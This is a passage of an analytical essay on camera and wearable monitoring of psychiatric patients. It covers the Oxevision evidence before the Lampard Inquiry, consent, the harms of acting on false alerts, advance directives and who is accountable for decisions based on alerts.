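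Later economic studies also assume that Oxevision reduces one-to-one observation. Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, statisticians at the University of Oxford, reviewed these studies at the Lampard Inquiry on 23 July 2026. In a model of psychiatric intensive care units by Malcolm and colleagues, Oxevision saved an average ward about £72,000 a year. Without the assumed reduction in one-to-one observation, the saving was £1,140, so about 98% of it came from staff spending fewer hours with patients. The model assumed a 7% reduction in those hours, but the data were also compatible with a 41% increase. A similar model of acute adult wards assumed a 20% reduction, with an interval from a 36% reduction to a 13% increase, and showed no saving when one-to-one observation was excluded. The manufacturer funded both studies.

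A trust that follows its own policy can therefore expect to save little money from the cameras. If it does save money, managers should find out which checks have stopped.

Fewer checks are not always worse for patients. Oxford Health noted in its pilot procedure that observations can disturb sleep and damage the relationship between patients and staff. At Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys, staff can use the camera to check pulse and breathing at night instead of disturbing a patient every hour, if the patient is on the ordinary level of observation and agrees. Staff still have to come to the door to take the reading. The camera is a substitute here too, but its use is open, limited to lower-risk patients and written into the care plan.

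The manufacturer's main reply is that the alerts help staff intervene. Laura Cozens, its head of patient safety, told the inquiry in October 2025 about 1,774 incidents in which Oxevision had helped staff respond to patients who could otherwise have come to serious harm. She also said it had helped prevent falls on a dementia ward and had freed staff from paperwork. East London NHS Foundation Trust, which uses the system only in seclusion areas, also values it as an extra safety net, but lists among the risks an "ongoing need to guard against substitution for in-person observation".

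Cozens's figure of 1,774 incidents is hard to interpret because it was reported without the number of alerts, the number of patients or the period covered. Staff might have found some of these patients on their next round anyway, and the count leaves out alerts that nobody answered. The figure for deaths under Oxevision monitoring has similar problems. Five EPUT patients monitored by the system died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension*, which relays a *Guardian* account of an October 2026 hearing. EconoTimes rightly adds that this does not establish that the system caused the deaths. Without the number of patients monitored and the death rate on similar wards without cameras, neither figure can show whether Oxevision makes a ward safer.

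Both sides could be right about what happens on the wards, because alerts can rescue some patients while false reassurance endangers others. Suppose, using invented figures, that staff without cameras miss five of every 100 moments when a patient needs urgent help, and that staff with cameras skip more checks and miss 15. Alerts would then have to bring someone in time in at least ten of those 15 cases to keep the ward as safe as it was. The ward would be safer than before if they succeeded in 12, leaving three patients without help, but more dangerous if they succeeded in only seven, leaving eight.

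That standard may be hardest to meet where it matters most, on wards with too few staff to complete their checks, because the same people also answer the alerts. In its June 2021 safety assessment of a pilot in a seclusion suite, NELFT identified the risk that staff would not act on a patient's dangerous location or activity, but rated it acceptable. By mid-2024 the trust had extended the system to bedrooms on 13 more wards, where staff may have many more rooms to watch.

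### What the studies found

Donnelly and Christodoulou reviewed 45 papers that the inquiry gave them. They found no randomised trial of Oxevision in mental health wards and concluded that the evidence gives "only limited and cautious support" for its use. In their view, the papers suggest that the technology is feasible but do not provide strong, independent evidence that it improves safety, is acceptable to patients or is worth its cost.

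They discussed four studies of patient safety in detail. Each compares incidents before and after wards installed the cameras.

| Study | Setting | Reported result | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ndebele and colleagues, 2022 | One male intensive care ward; 31 patients; a year before and a year after | Fewer assaults and less rapid tranquillisation | No comparison ward; two authors worked for the manufacturer |
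| Wright and Singh | Two dementia wards; 12 months before and 22 after | Fewer night-time falls and emergency department visits | No comparison ward; unequal periods |
| Ndebele and colleagues, 2024 | One male and one female ward, with comparison wards | 44% relative reduction in bedroom self-harm | Unexplained rise on the comparison wards; manufacturer's staff took part |
| Kekic and colleagues, 2026 | Pooled data from six trusts | A "promising association" with fewer safety incidents | No formal test of whether the results were similar enough to pool |

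Wright and Singh also reported a 71% fall in hours of enhanced observation, but the hospital changed its policy during the study, so the fall can't be attributed to the cameras.

The clearest published dispute is over the 44% figure. Bedroom self-harm fell by 22% on the wards with Oxevision, but the fall was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval included an increase. Ndebele and colleagues got 44% by comparing this change with the change on the comparison wards, where self-harm rose. The two percentages imply a rise of about 39% (0.78 / 1.39 ≈ 0.56). Chua and colleagues replied that setting a fall on one ward against a rise on another exaggerates the benefit.

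Christodoulou called that criticism fair. Donnelly agreed that the rise was "doing a lot of the lifting", but added that a consistent rise across many comparison wards would make the 22% fall more impressive. The method is legitimate, because a comparison group is meant to show what would have happened otherwise. But nobody knows why self-harm rose on this handful of wards, which the researchers had not chosen at random, and a few very unwell patients could have caused it. The 22% fall is not a safe estimate of the effect either, since using it that way assumes that nothing else changed.

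The meta-analysis by Kekic and colleagues extends a 2023 paper that its journal retracted. The 2023 paper listed the manufacturer as some authors' employer but did not repeat this in its conflicts of interest section. Reviewers could not see the authors' names or employers, so they did not know about the connection. Kekic disagreed with the retraction on behalf of all the authors. The undeclared interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, but the meta-analysis has the weaknesses of the small before-and-after studies it combines.

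Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026) lists a critique arguing that a meta-analysis found no statistically significant association between the cameras and four of five measures of safety. Stop Oxevision is a campaign by current and former patients that wants the cameras removed. A non-significant result doesn't show that the cameras have no effect, particularly when the studies are small.

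On 15 July 2026, eight days before the statisticians gave evidence, a journal retracted a further economic study, by Buckley and colleagues. The editors cited inconsistent data sources, poorly justified assumptions and a risk of bias. Buckley and colleagues agreed to the retraction. They did not have access to the clinical data from all five studies behind their model. According to the paper's disclosures, the manufacturer also took part in the decision to publish it.

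Two broader reviews were no more encouraging. In 2024, Griffiths and colleagues published a systematic review of 32 studies of surveillance technology in inpatient and acute mental health care. They judged the numerical results too different to combine and found insufficient evidence that the technology was achieving its aims, including better safety and lower costs. Supporters and critics of the technology could both cite this review, because insufficient evidence of benefit is not evidence of harm. A rapid review by the research company SQW for the Care Quality Commission, which regulates English health services, also found the evidence limited. Much of it came from organisations with an interest in the technology or from campaigners against it, and few studies covered patients' experiences.

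Better research is possible. Donnelly said that a trial could randomise patients, rooms or whole wards, and that its designers would have to consider whether cameras reduce visits in person. Randomising whole wards seems the best way to test this. If only half the rooms on a ward had cameras, staff might neglect the patients in those rooms, or use the time saved to visit the other patients more. Either change would distort the comparison. A useful trial would record visits and the time from each alert to someone's arrival, as well as self-harm, falls and assaults.

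### Consent

Patients who can't refuse camera monitoring have no say over the alerts it produces. In March 2026 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which handles complaints about the NHS in England, upheld this concern in the case of Miss B, a former EPUT patient. She had entered one of the trust's wards in October 2021, at first under one-to-one observation. The ombudsman told EPUT to pay her £925 for the impact on her, according to *NHS trust criticised for remote patient monitoring*. Stop Oxevision reports that the decision concerned failings in the trust's use of Oxevision in her treatment and also required changes to the trust's policies.

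EPUT had already introduced a new procedure on 7 May 2025, following NHS guidance from February. BBC News' *Inquiry 'extremely dissatisfied' with health trust* reports that the trust told the inquiry about the change so late that the chair, Baroness Lampard, postponed the evidence and said she was "extremely dissatisfied". In October 2025, Trent said that staff now actively sought patients' consent. Hat Porter of Stop Oxevision told the inquiry that EPUT had not explicitly sought consent before, and that its posters described the system vaguely.

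An assurance review in 2025 raised doubts about how well the trust's consent process worked. The Lampard Inquiry's *Hearing day 55 evidence* lists this review and the minutes of an extraordinary EPUT board meeting about Oxevision. According to Stop Oxevision's account of these documents, the review gave only "limited assurance". After the ombudsman's decision, the trust considered pausing the system or keeping it with immediate controls. It chose to keep the system but leave each camera off unless the patient gives informed consent, and it commissioned a wider review.

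Other trusts' arrangements vary with the type of room.

| Trust | Where it uses Oxevision | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Health | 25 of 26 mental health wards | Opt-in; clinicians can override the wishes of a patient who lacks capacity if this is in the patient's best interests |
| NELFT | Seclusion rooms and rooms for people whom police have detained for assessment | On by default; bedrooms had moved to opt-in before the trust withdrew most of the cameras |
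| ELFT | Seclusion areas on 13 wards | Not always sought; no opt-out without clinicians' agreement |
| South London and Maudsley | No longer in use; formerly one seclusion room and a unit for a single patient | Not sought |

ELFT argues that patients in seclusion are often too unwell or distressed for a meaningful discussion, and that waiting for consent could delay monitoring and add to their distress. This is a reasonable argument for acting without consent in an emergency, but a weaker one for having no standard way to ask for consent, since a patient may be able to decide a few hours later.

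NELFT's experience suggests that an opt-in rule alone is not enough. By October 2023, its procedure required opt-in consent in bedrooms, but when the trust reviewed the system in July 2025, it found little evidence that consent was fully informed, voluntary and free from coercion. Patients may agree because they think refusing will delay their discharge. The review recommended ending the use of Oxevision in all bedrooms and phasing it out in seclusion areas. A second paper, in January 2026, recommended keeping it in seclusion areas with stronger governance, and the trust has done so.

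Opt-in consent also changes how staff should interpret the screen. If some patients refuse the camera, the lack of an alert means different things in different rooms, and staff have to know which cameras are off. Donnelly and Christodoulou also noted that refusals reduce any benefit, while the trust may go on paying the same licence fee.

Some patients may have a clinical reason to refuse monitoring. Sophie Alderman was 27 when she killed herself at Rochford Hospital in August 2022, while under Oxevision monitoring. Her mother, Tammy Smith, told the inquiry that the monitoring was unsafe and had contributed to her daughter's paranoia. In a Press Association report carried by Hits Radio (Essex), *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*, Smith says that Alderman feared being spied on and that there was no clear record of her consent. A camera can therefore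 worsen the illness of the patient it is meant to protect, and a count of successful alerts would not show this harm.

Cozens accepted that filming someone 24 hours a day was "possibly" a very significant invasion of privacy and that the system might not suit everyone. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, opened an inquiry into the system (Weaver, 2026, *ICO watchdog opens inquiry into cameras in mental health patients’ bedrooms*, *Guardian*). Weaver reports that 40% of NHS mental health trusts use it, but according to evidence to the Lampard Inquiry, about half do. The manufacturer told Novara Media that it works with trusts to ensure rigorous compliance and that patient safety is its "absolute priority" (*‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts*).

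### Calls for suspension

In December 2025, Brenda Campbell KC, representing Stop Oxevision and others, asked the chair, Lampard, to recommend that EPUT safely stop using Oxevision in bedrooms within three months. Lampard replied that she would seek more evidence first, but would not hesitate to make an interim recommendation if she thought one necessary. Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026) reports that in early October 2026 she set the test as whether an issue "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety".

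The inquiry returned to the question on 20 October. Peter Mant KC, representing more than 70 bereaved families, asked for Oxevision to be suspended across England and for compulsory lifesaving training for mental health staff. He argued that staff had relied on remote monitoring instead of visits. Campbell asked for an end to its use in bedrooms and wards. The National Survivor User Network, a charity led by people with experience of mental illness, wants trusts to stop using Oxevision in every setting, as it had argued in September.

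The studies don't show whether the system has made wards safer or more dangerous, so they can't establish whether suspending it would save lives. The case for suspending it in bedrooms is still strong, because filming people where they sleep certainly intrudes on their privacy, the benefit is unproven after years of use, and a trust should have to justify the intrusion. The case is less clear in seclusion, where entering the room can be dangerous for staff and a patient may need monitoring after rapid tranquillisation. In either setting, a ward that has come to rely on the cameras would need to restore its checks before switching the cameras off, or the suspension could put patients at risk.

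By early December 2026 there was no public report of an interim recommendation on Oxevision. The Lampard Inquiry has announced further hearings for 2027 on its *Updates* page, and the chair's final recommendations will not come before then.

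## The risks of acting on an alert

A nurse who gets a camera alert on a ward can go and check on the patient, but someone who gets an alert about a person at home has to choose a response from a distance. Depending on that response, a false alert can take up a minute of the patient's time or lead to the loss of their job.

| Response | Possible benefit | Harm if the alert is false | Can it be undone? |
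|---|---|---|---|
| Message asking how the patient is | The patient notices a change or asks for help | Worry, irritation, a reminder of being ill | Usually within hours, though repeated messages add up |
| Phone call | The reviewer hears the explanation and judges the risk | Anxiety, a feeling of being watched, embarrassment if others overhear | Mostly |
| Earlier appointment | A clinician makes a full assessment | Lost time and wages; another patient may wait longer | Mostly for the person flagged, not always for the other patient |
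| Medication change | Treatment may stop an episode from developing | Side effects; a stable patient may become unstable | Partly; some movement disorders caused by antipsychotics are permanent |
| Contact with relatives | They may know where the patient is and be able to help | Loss of privacy, conflict at home | No, because relatives can't unlearn what they hear |
| Welfare check | Someone may find the patient in time | Fear, humiliation in front of neighbours, occasionally injury or death | Sometimes |
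| Involuntary admission | Safety and urgent treatment | Loss of liberty, income and trust in services | Discharge restores liberty but may not restore the rest |

Not all patients would rank these risks in the same order. Someone with a violent partner may fear a call to that partner far more than a new prescription.

Admitting a patient to hospital needs much stronger evidence than the other responses to an alert. If patients have a 1% chance of suicide in the next year, psychiatrists would have to keep 100 of them in hospital for that year to save one life, even if admission prevented every suicide. Ortiz and Mulsant regard keeping that many patients in hospital as impossible.

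### The case for acting early

The argument for responding to alerts rests on three premises:

- Monitoring can detect an episode early enough for someone to do something about it.
- Patients do better if treatment starts then than if it starts once the episode is obvious.
- The response does less harm than waiting would, counting the people who were never ill.

All three have to hold. If treatment works just as well a week later, for instance, even very accurate alerts add nothing.

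The evidence for early detection is mixed. *Performance of active and passive ambulatory assessment measures and mood monitoring* reviews 42 studies of bipolar disorder with 7,813 participants. Some self-report measures agreed well with established clinical scales. There was little evidence for passive measures, and the review concludes that this evidence does not establish that they measure mood validly or reliably.

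Sleep is one of the more promising signals. *Sleep fluctuations precede self-reported mood changes in bipolar disorder* followed a small group of outpatients for a year and found that changes in time spent in bed tended to come before changes in mood. But the analysis set no minimum size for either change, so many of the changes may have been ordinary ups and downs. A patient could reasonably treat a change in sleep as a prompt to go to bed on time, but it is weak grounds for a psychiatrist to change a prescription.

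Better evidence that early action helps comes from a trial without sensors. In 1999, Perry and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* on a trial of 69 patients with bipolar disorder, in which they taught one group to recognise their own early symptoms and seek treatment promptly. It took 65 weeks for a quarter of the trained group to have a manic relapse, against 17 weeks in the comparison group. The training had no such effect on depression. Acting on early signs of mania can work, at least when the patient spots them and wants help, but an alert from a watch may reach a clinician when the patient has not noticed the signs and does not want help.

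### Trials with a clinician watching the data

Danish researchers have tested the whole process, from phone data to a clinician's response, more often than anyone else. Patients reported their mood, sleep and medication every day, and their phones also recorded data passively. A study nurse reviewed the data and contacted patients who seemed to be deteriorating.

*Daily electronic self-monitoring in bipolar disorder* reports the first of these trials, MONARCA I. The comparison group also received smartphones, but for ordinary use. MONARCA II compared a newer system with standard treatment (Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues, 2019, *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring on illness activity in bipolar disorder*). The RADMIS trial, described in *Reducing the rate of psychiatric re-admissions in bipolar disorder* (2021), recruited patients who had just left hospital. The later SmartBipolar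 trial compared monitoring with and without clinicians' feedback.

| Trial | Patients | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONARCA I | 78 | 6 months | No significant effect on depressive or manic symptoms |
| MONARCA II | 129 | 9 months | Depression score 0.61 points higher with monitoring (95% CI −0.77 to 2.00); mania score 0.25 lower (−1.1 to 0.59) |
| RADMIS | 98 | 6 months | No significant difference in readmissions (hazard ratio 1.05) |
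| SmartBipolar | 201 | 6 months | No difference in mood instability (0; 95% CI −0.16 to 0.16) |

These results are more informative than those of a typical series of small failed trials. In MONARCA II, the confidence interval rules out an average improvement of more than about 0.8 points on a 52-point depression scale. The typical patient did not improve much, though a few may have.

The secondary results are harder to interpret. In MONARCA II, monitored patients had a higher risk of depressive episodes and a lower risk of manic ones. *Reducing the rate and duration of Re-ADMISsions* says that the system in MONARCA I also seemed to reduce manic symptoms but might sustain depressive ones, and suggests paying attention to rumination. Recording a low mood every day could plausibly keep a depressed person's mind on it. In RADMIS, however, the monitored group had more manic symptoms, so the apparent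 protection against mania may have been chance.

Patients in MONARCA II also reported better quality of life and less stress, though they knew which group they were in, which could have influenced their answers. Feeling looked after is a real benefit, and a service may decide it is worth paying for, but it is not the same as preventing relapse.

Monitoring by a nurse made so little difference possibly because the data were too poor to show which patients to call, or because the nurse's advice didn't change treatment. The MONARCA II patients had left the specialist clinic and were under the care of community centres, private psychiatrists or general practitioners, so the nurse who saw the warnings didn't prescribe their medication. In RADMIS, 53% of the comparison group dropped out, against 22% of the monitored group, which makes that trial's result less reliable as evidence for or against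 monitoring.

A trial in Dresden could separate some of these explanations. According to Tundra Space's *Smartphone-based Ambulatory Assessment of Early Warning Signs*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, the trial enrolled 148 people with bipolar disorder and monitored them all the same way for 18 months. In one group, the psychiatrist contacted the patient whenever the phone data crossed a personal threshold, while in the other, the psychiatrist never saw the results. Any difference between the groups would therefore come from acting on the alerts. The trial finished in May 2023, but its investigators do not appear to have published the outcome.

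Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions*, pooled eight trials of mood monitoring with 1,230 participants, including the first three Danish trials. In bipolar disorder, the pooled effect on depression was close to zero, at −0.08 standard deviations (95% CI −0.31 to 0.15). For mania, the interval ran from −0.34 to 0.01, so a small benefit is possible. In depression without bipolar disorder, two trials suggested a small improvement after 12 months. The review found too little evidence to pool results on relapse or readmission, which are the outcomes an alert service is meant to change.

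The most encouraging result comes from LiveWell, an American app that included a human coach. The Hospitalist reports that among participants at low risk of relapse, an estimated 12% relapsed within 48 weeks, compared with 37.2% of those without the app. Relapse rates did not differ in the high-risk group. This result comes from comparisons within subgroups and needs to be replicated. If it holds up, it is a problem for alert services, because they mostly want to monitor the people at highest risk.

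### Outreach to people whom software flags

REACH VET, the American veterans' programme, provides evidence on whether contacting flagged people helps, though it has no sensor data. McCarthy and colleagues published an evaluation of about 173,000 veterans in *JAMA Network Open* in 2021. They compared six-month changes among flagged veterans with changes among veterans just below the cut-off, and then compared that difference with the same difference before the programme began.

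Flagged veterans completed more outpatient appointments and were more likely to get a new safety plan. They had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits, and about 5% fewer documented suicide attempts. The evaluation found no significant difference in deaths by suicide.

This is decent evidence that the programme changed care. The fall in documented attempts is unlikely to come from worse recording, because more contact with clinicians would tend to reveal more attempts. But nobody randomised the veterans, and the same hospitals were doing other suicide-prevention work. Deaths are also rare enough that the evaluation could have missed a modest effect. It covers the original algorithm, not the version the department introduced in 2025.

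A randomised trial of outreach is a reason for caution. Simon and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2022) studied more than 18,000 American outpatients who had said on a routine questionnaire that they often thought about death or self-harm. The researchers offered one group care management and another an online course in coping skills, mostly by message, while a third group received only usual care. Care management did not reduce self-harm, and the risk of self-harm was 29% higher in the group offered the skills course than under usual care (confidence interval 2% to 64%).

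Nobody knows why. Few people took up the full course, and an offer of help that feels impersonal may be worse than none. The trial didn't use alerts from wearables, but its outreach was similar to what a monitoring service might send, a friendly and inexpensive message to many people. The trial suggests that even a light response can do harm.

### Harm from being monitored

Astill Wright, Monk-Cunliffe and colleagues, in *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment*, looked for harms in 77 studies of people with depression or bipolar disorder. Only 15 of the studies reported any adverse events. The pooled figure was 4%, with these components:

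| Adverse event | Pooled share of participants | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Burden or stress | 4% | 2% to 7% |
| Worse mood | 2% | 1% to 2% |
| Self-harm | 5% | −2% to 10% |
| Hospital admission | 6% | 4% to 9% |

The review could not establish whether monitoring caused these outcomes. People with mood disorders sometimes harm themselves or go into hospital whether or not an app is recording their mood. The interval for self-harm includes negative values, which are impossible for a share of people, because there was so little data. The figure for worse mood is the most consistent, but it comes from only four studies.

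In three trials with a suitable comparison group, the odds of finding the study burdensome or stressful were 3.4 times as high with monitoring, but the interval (0.6 to 18.8) includes no effect. The true rate of harm could be higher or lower than 4%. Most studies did not measure harm, and those that did often counted only people who dropped out, which misses anyone who felt worse but stayed in the study. These results do not separate the effect of wearing a device from the effect of a false alert.

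In the Rhythms trial, the prospect of a response itself worried some participants. Epperson and colleagues interviewed 19 people, and six disliked the message saying that someone might contact them because of their answers. Three worried about what would happen if they gave negative answers. Others in the trial welcomed the contact, so a single policy won't suit everyone.

False alerts could do widespread physical harm through changes in medication. The clinic of 1,000 people has 14 correct and 67 false alerts a week. This example assumes that changing medication stops one real episode in five and gives one patient in ten a troublesome side effect. If the clinic changed medication after every alert, it would stop about three episodes a week and cause about eight cases of side effects, most of them in people who were well. If it changed medication only when a questionnaire confirmed the alert,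 it would stop two or three episodes and cause two cases of side effects. The rates for medication are invented, but the reason to assess patients before prescribing doesn't depend on them.

### Police visits and forced admission

A welfare check can save the life of someone who has taken an overdose and can't reach the phone. But it also sends strangers, who in the United States are often armed, to the door of a person who may be frightened, paranoid or asleep. The *Washington Post*'s database of fatal shootings by American police, which begins in 2015, records signs of mental illness in about one in five of the people killed. Those deaths followed many kinds of call, so the database can't be used to calculate the risk of a single welfare check. That risk is surely small, but the patient would not have faced it if nobody had acted on the alert.

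The number of police visits depends heavily on the rule for missed calls. At the Rhythms alert rate, a service with 10,000 patients would get about 32 emergency alerts a week. If staff failed to reach about 30% of those people, as in the trials with sailors and veterans, and sent the police after three missed calls, there would be nearly ten visits a week. Most people who miss three calls are probably at work, in the shower or avoiding an unknown number.

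The police may not visit when a monitoring service asks them to. Since 2023, police forces in England have been adopting a policy called Right Care, Right Person, under which officers generally attend health-related calls only if there is a crime or an immediate risk of serious harm. So a monitoring service in England has to arrange beforehand for a crisis team or ambulance service to respond.

The effects of involuntary admission are hard to measure because the people doctors admit are usually more ill than those they release. In a 2025 working paper, the economists Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy addressed this problem using evaluations in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where people are assigned to doctors almost at random and some doctors admit a far larger share than others. For people whom some doctors would admit and others would release, admission nearly doubled the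 chance of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months. It also nearly doubled the chance of being charged with a violent crime.

The finding provides little evidence about people in obvious danger, whom every doctor would admit. But admitting people because of an alert would add borderline cases, since the obvious ones tend to be noticed without software. Hospital may not be the cautious choice for borderline patients.

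School monitoring shows that a text alert can lead to force. American schools use software to scan what pupils write on school accounts, and school staff, not clinicians, review the alerts. The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that nearly 500 alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, had led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation. In Lawrence, Kansas, officials judged almost two thirds of about 1,200 flagged incidents to be non-issues. Some of the children hospitalised in Polk County may have been in real danger, but we can't tell from the figures how many. Health services have better-trained reviewers, but a nurse who has never met the patient and fears blame for a death could also seek involuntary hospitalisation.

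### Stigma, records and hiding symptoms

A false alert can affect a person long after the response to it ends. If "possible mania" stays in the record, the next doctor may mistake ordinary enthusiasm for a symptom or attribute chest pain to anxiety. If an alert leads to a formal commitment, that has legal consequences too. In the United States, for example, federal law bars people who have been committed to a mental institution from owning a gun, and regaining that right can take a separate legal process.

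Stigma may be worse when the device is visible or the alert goes to other people. In the adverse-events review by Astill Wright and colleagues, only one of the 24 studies with usability data mentioned concern about stigma, while five mentioned privacy and two described monitoring as an unwelcome reminder of illness. Those counts depend on what researchers asked, and they leave out people who refused to join a study because they didn't want an employer or flatmate to find out.

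Patients can protect themselves by hiding symptoms, as many of Knorr and Ammerman's participants did, or by taking the device off. Jones and colleagues interviewed 40 young Americans about involuntary hospital stays. They found that many trusted clinicians less afterwards, and some no longer told clinicians about suicidal thoughts.

A heavy-handed response therefore damages the monitoring as well as the patient. The clinic of 1,000 sends about 3,500 false alerts a year. If one in 50 of these alerts led a patient to stop wearing the watch, the clinic would lose data from about 70 patients a year. Those who stopped would probably include people with the most reason to fear a crisis team.

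### Does consent given when well still count?

Most monitoring programmes ask for consent when the patient is well enough to give it. The difficult cases arise when a reviewer later responds to an alert and the patient refuses contact.

Some clinicians favour acting on the earlier consent because mania can destroy the judgement that a person needs to recognise it. A man who is becoming manic may empty his savings, end his marriage and then spend years regretting that nobody stepped in. When he was well, he knew this could happen and asked for help. A psychiatrist who accepts his refusal now puts a decision made during a few weeks of illness above one he made with a clear head. Waiting until he is dangerous isn't kinder, because by then the only options left may involve police and a locked ward.

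In a UK survey of 565 people with bipolar disorder, which Gergel and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2021, 82% supported self-binding directives, in which people ask in advance for treatment that they expect to refuse when ill. Most supporters said that illness distorts their thinking. The respondents may not represent all patients, and supporting the idea is easier than living under it. Still, the result makes it hard to dismiss these directives as something doctors impose.

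The patient-rights objection is about who decides that a person is ill. If the software flags a man as manic and he denies it, the reviewer may treat his denial as another symptom. The alert then counts against the word of the only person who could correct it. In the clinic of 1,000, 67 of the 81 people flagged each week are well, and their refusals are ordinary decisions by competent adults. People without a diagnosis can quit a job, give money away or stay up all night without explaining themselves to a nurse.

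The objection also applies to accurate alerts. A patient who agreed to monitoring to get out of hospital sooner may not have agreed freely, and someone who signs a general consent form can't know what he will want months later. The United Nations committee that oversees the disability-rights convention argues that states should help disabled people make their own decisions, even in a crisis, rather than let others decide for them. On that view, overriding a refusal because someone has a psychiatric diagnosis is discrimination, even when the intention is to help.

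The two sides disagree most about a refusal by someone who is ill. They should be able to agree that an alert can't establish whether he is ill. A clinician has to speak to him and assess whether he can understand and weigh the decision. If he can, his present refusal should override his earlier consent, because consent is valid only if a competent person can withdraw it.

If he can't, a specific instruction deserves much more weight than a general one such as "I agree to monitoring and appropriate follow-up", which gives a reviewer almost no guidance. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues propose "personalized roadmaps", in which patient and clinician agree beforehand what the devices will track, who will see the results, what level calls for action, and what happens when the patient disputes the software's output. In such a plan, a patient might write: "If I sleep less than four hours for three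 nights, text me. If I don't reply by evening, ring my sister, not my husband. She may hold my bank card for a week. Don't send the police unless I've said that I plan to kill myself or she thinks I'm in danger."

Plans of this kind can reduce coercion. In *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2022, Tinland and colleagues reported a French trial of 394 people with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar disorder. Peer workers offered one group help with writing advance directives. Over a year, 27% of that group had a compulsory admission, against 40% of the comparison group. An earlier English trial of joint crisis plans, by Thornicroft and colleagues, found almost no difference in compulsory admissions among 569 participants (18% against 20%). The researchers thought that clinicians had often not engaged properly with the plans. A directive won't help if the person responding to an alert hasn't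 read it, so an alert service should show it on the same screen as the alert.

Neither trial involved wearables, and neither shows how a service should handle a directive that the patient now rejects. The law on such directives varies by country. The Netherlands lets patients write self-binding directives that can authorise compulsory care. In England, an advance refusal of treatment is normally binding, but doctors can override it for most psychiatric treatment if they detain the patient under the Mental Health Act.

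Danger is the strongest ground for overriding a refusal, and most legal systems accept it in some form. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court required "clear and convincing" evidence before a state could commit someone indefinitely, though short emergency holds require less. An alert that is correct 17% of the time falls far short of that standard. Even a correct alert would not establish danger, because most people in a depressive or manic episode are not about to hurt anyone.

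An alert can justify trying to contact the patient, but the reviewer needs evidence from that contact to justify doing anything more. A patient who says he has a plan, the means and an intention to die tonight has given strong evidence. Sending help against his wishes is then defensible, even if his directive forbids it, because his death would end any chance of his changing his mind. If a patient has only slept badly, sounds irritable and wants to be left alone, the reviewer can offer an appointment, tell him how to get help and leave him alone, accepting that this will occasionally be a mistake.

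## Who is accountable

When a reviewer does not intervene and the patient comes to harm, people ask who was accountable. The word has several meanings. Someone is responsible for a task if it is their job. Someone is answerable for an outcome if they have to explain it to the patient, an employer, a regulator or a coroner. Someone is legally liable if a court can punish them or order them to pay compensation.

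Responsibility, accountability and liability can fall on different people. A nurse at a monitoring centre is responsible for opening alerts, while the medical director may have to explain a death at the inquest. The nurse's employer usually pays any damages, because English and American law make employers liable for their staff's negligence at work. An organisation may also be held accountable without a court finding it liable, as when the ombudsman told the Essex trust to pay a former patient over its use of ward cameras.

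Fink-Samnick (2026), in *Mental Health and AI in Case Management*, asks who is accountable when a decision supported by AI affects someone's life. A common answer is the clinician, for these reasons:

1. The clinician makes the final decision about an alert.
2. Whoever makes the final decision answers for it.
3. So the clinician answers for the alert's consequences.

### Who really decides

Holding the clinician accountable gives the patient a named person who could lose her professional licence, and it stops a hospital from blaming a computer. But being responsible for her own decision doesn't make the clinician responsible for everything that follows from the alert, including the effects of a threshold that somebody else chose. Several people can also be accountable for one outcome. If a nurse carelessly dismisses a correct alert on a day when her manager gave her 200 alerts to review,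 blaming the nurse doesn't excuse the manager.

The last person to handle an alert does not always decide what happens next. A nurse on a night shift might have 40 alerts to handle in eight hours, or 12 minutes each. Her screen shows "possible mania" without the sleep data behind it, and she can't open the patient's record. Under the protocol, she must request a welfare check after three unanswered calls. She calls three times, gets no answer, and requests the check. She was the last person to handle the alert, but the people who wrote the protocol made the decision. The monitor in the Rhythms trial worked under a similar rule for emergencies.

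It is fair to hold a reviewer accountable for a decision about an alert if she could have decided differently with the time and information she had, and if that different decision would have stood. If either condition was not met, she was carrying out someone else's decision.

In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice held that, under European data protection law, the score itself can count as an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. The case concerned loans and privacy rights, not negligence, but a monitoring service that expects staff to approve nearly every alert would have similar difficulty arguing that the staff make the decisions.

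### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how blame for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

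One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, a relief valve then stuck open, and operators who misread the situation shut off the emergency pumps. Early news coverage blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level that mattered, so operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble.

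Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects to ending the explanation there. A reviewer who sees an inferred diagnosis but not the data is in a similar position to the operators, because the reviewer has to judge the patient's condition from an indicator that may be wrong.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. American accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber had managed safety poorly. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

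Defenders of the original argument can reply that clinicians have always answered for judgements based on imperfect tests. A doctor who sends home a man with crushing chest pain because his heart tracing looked normal can't blame the machine. Nobody expects the designers of a depression questionnaire to answer for every patient it misses, and the designers of a watch seem to be in the same position.

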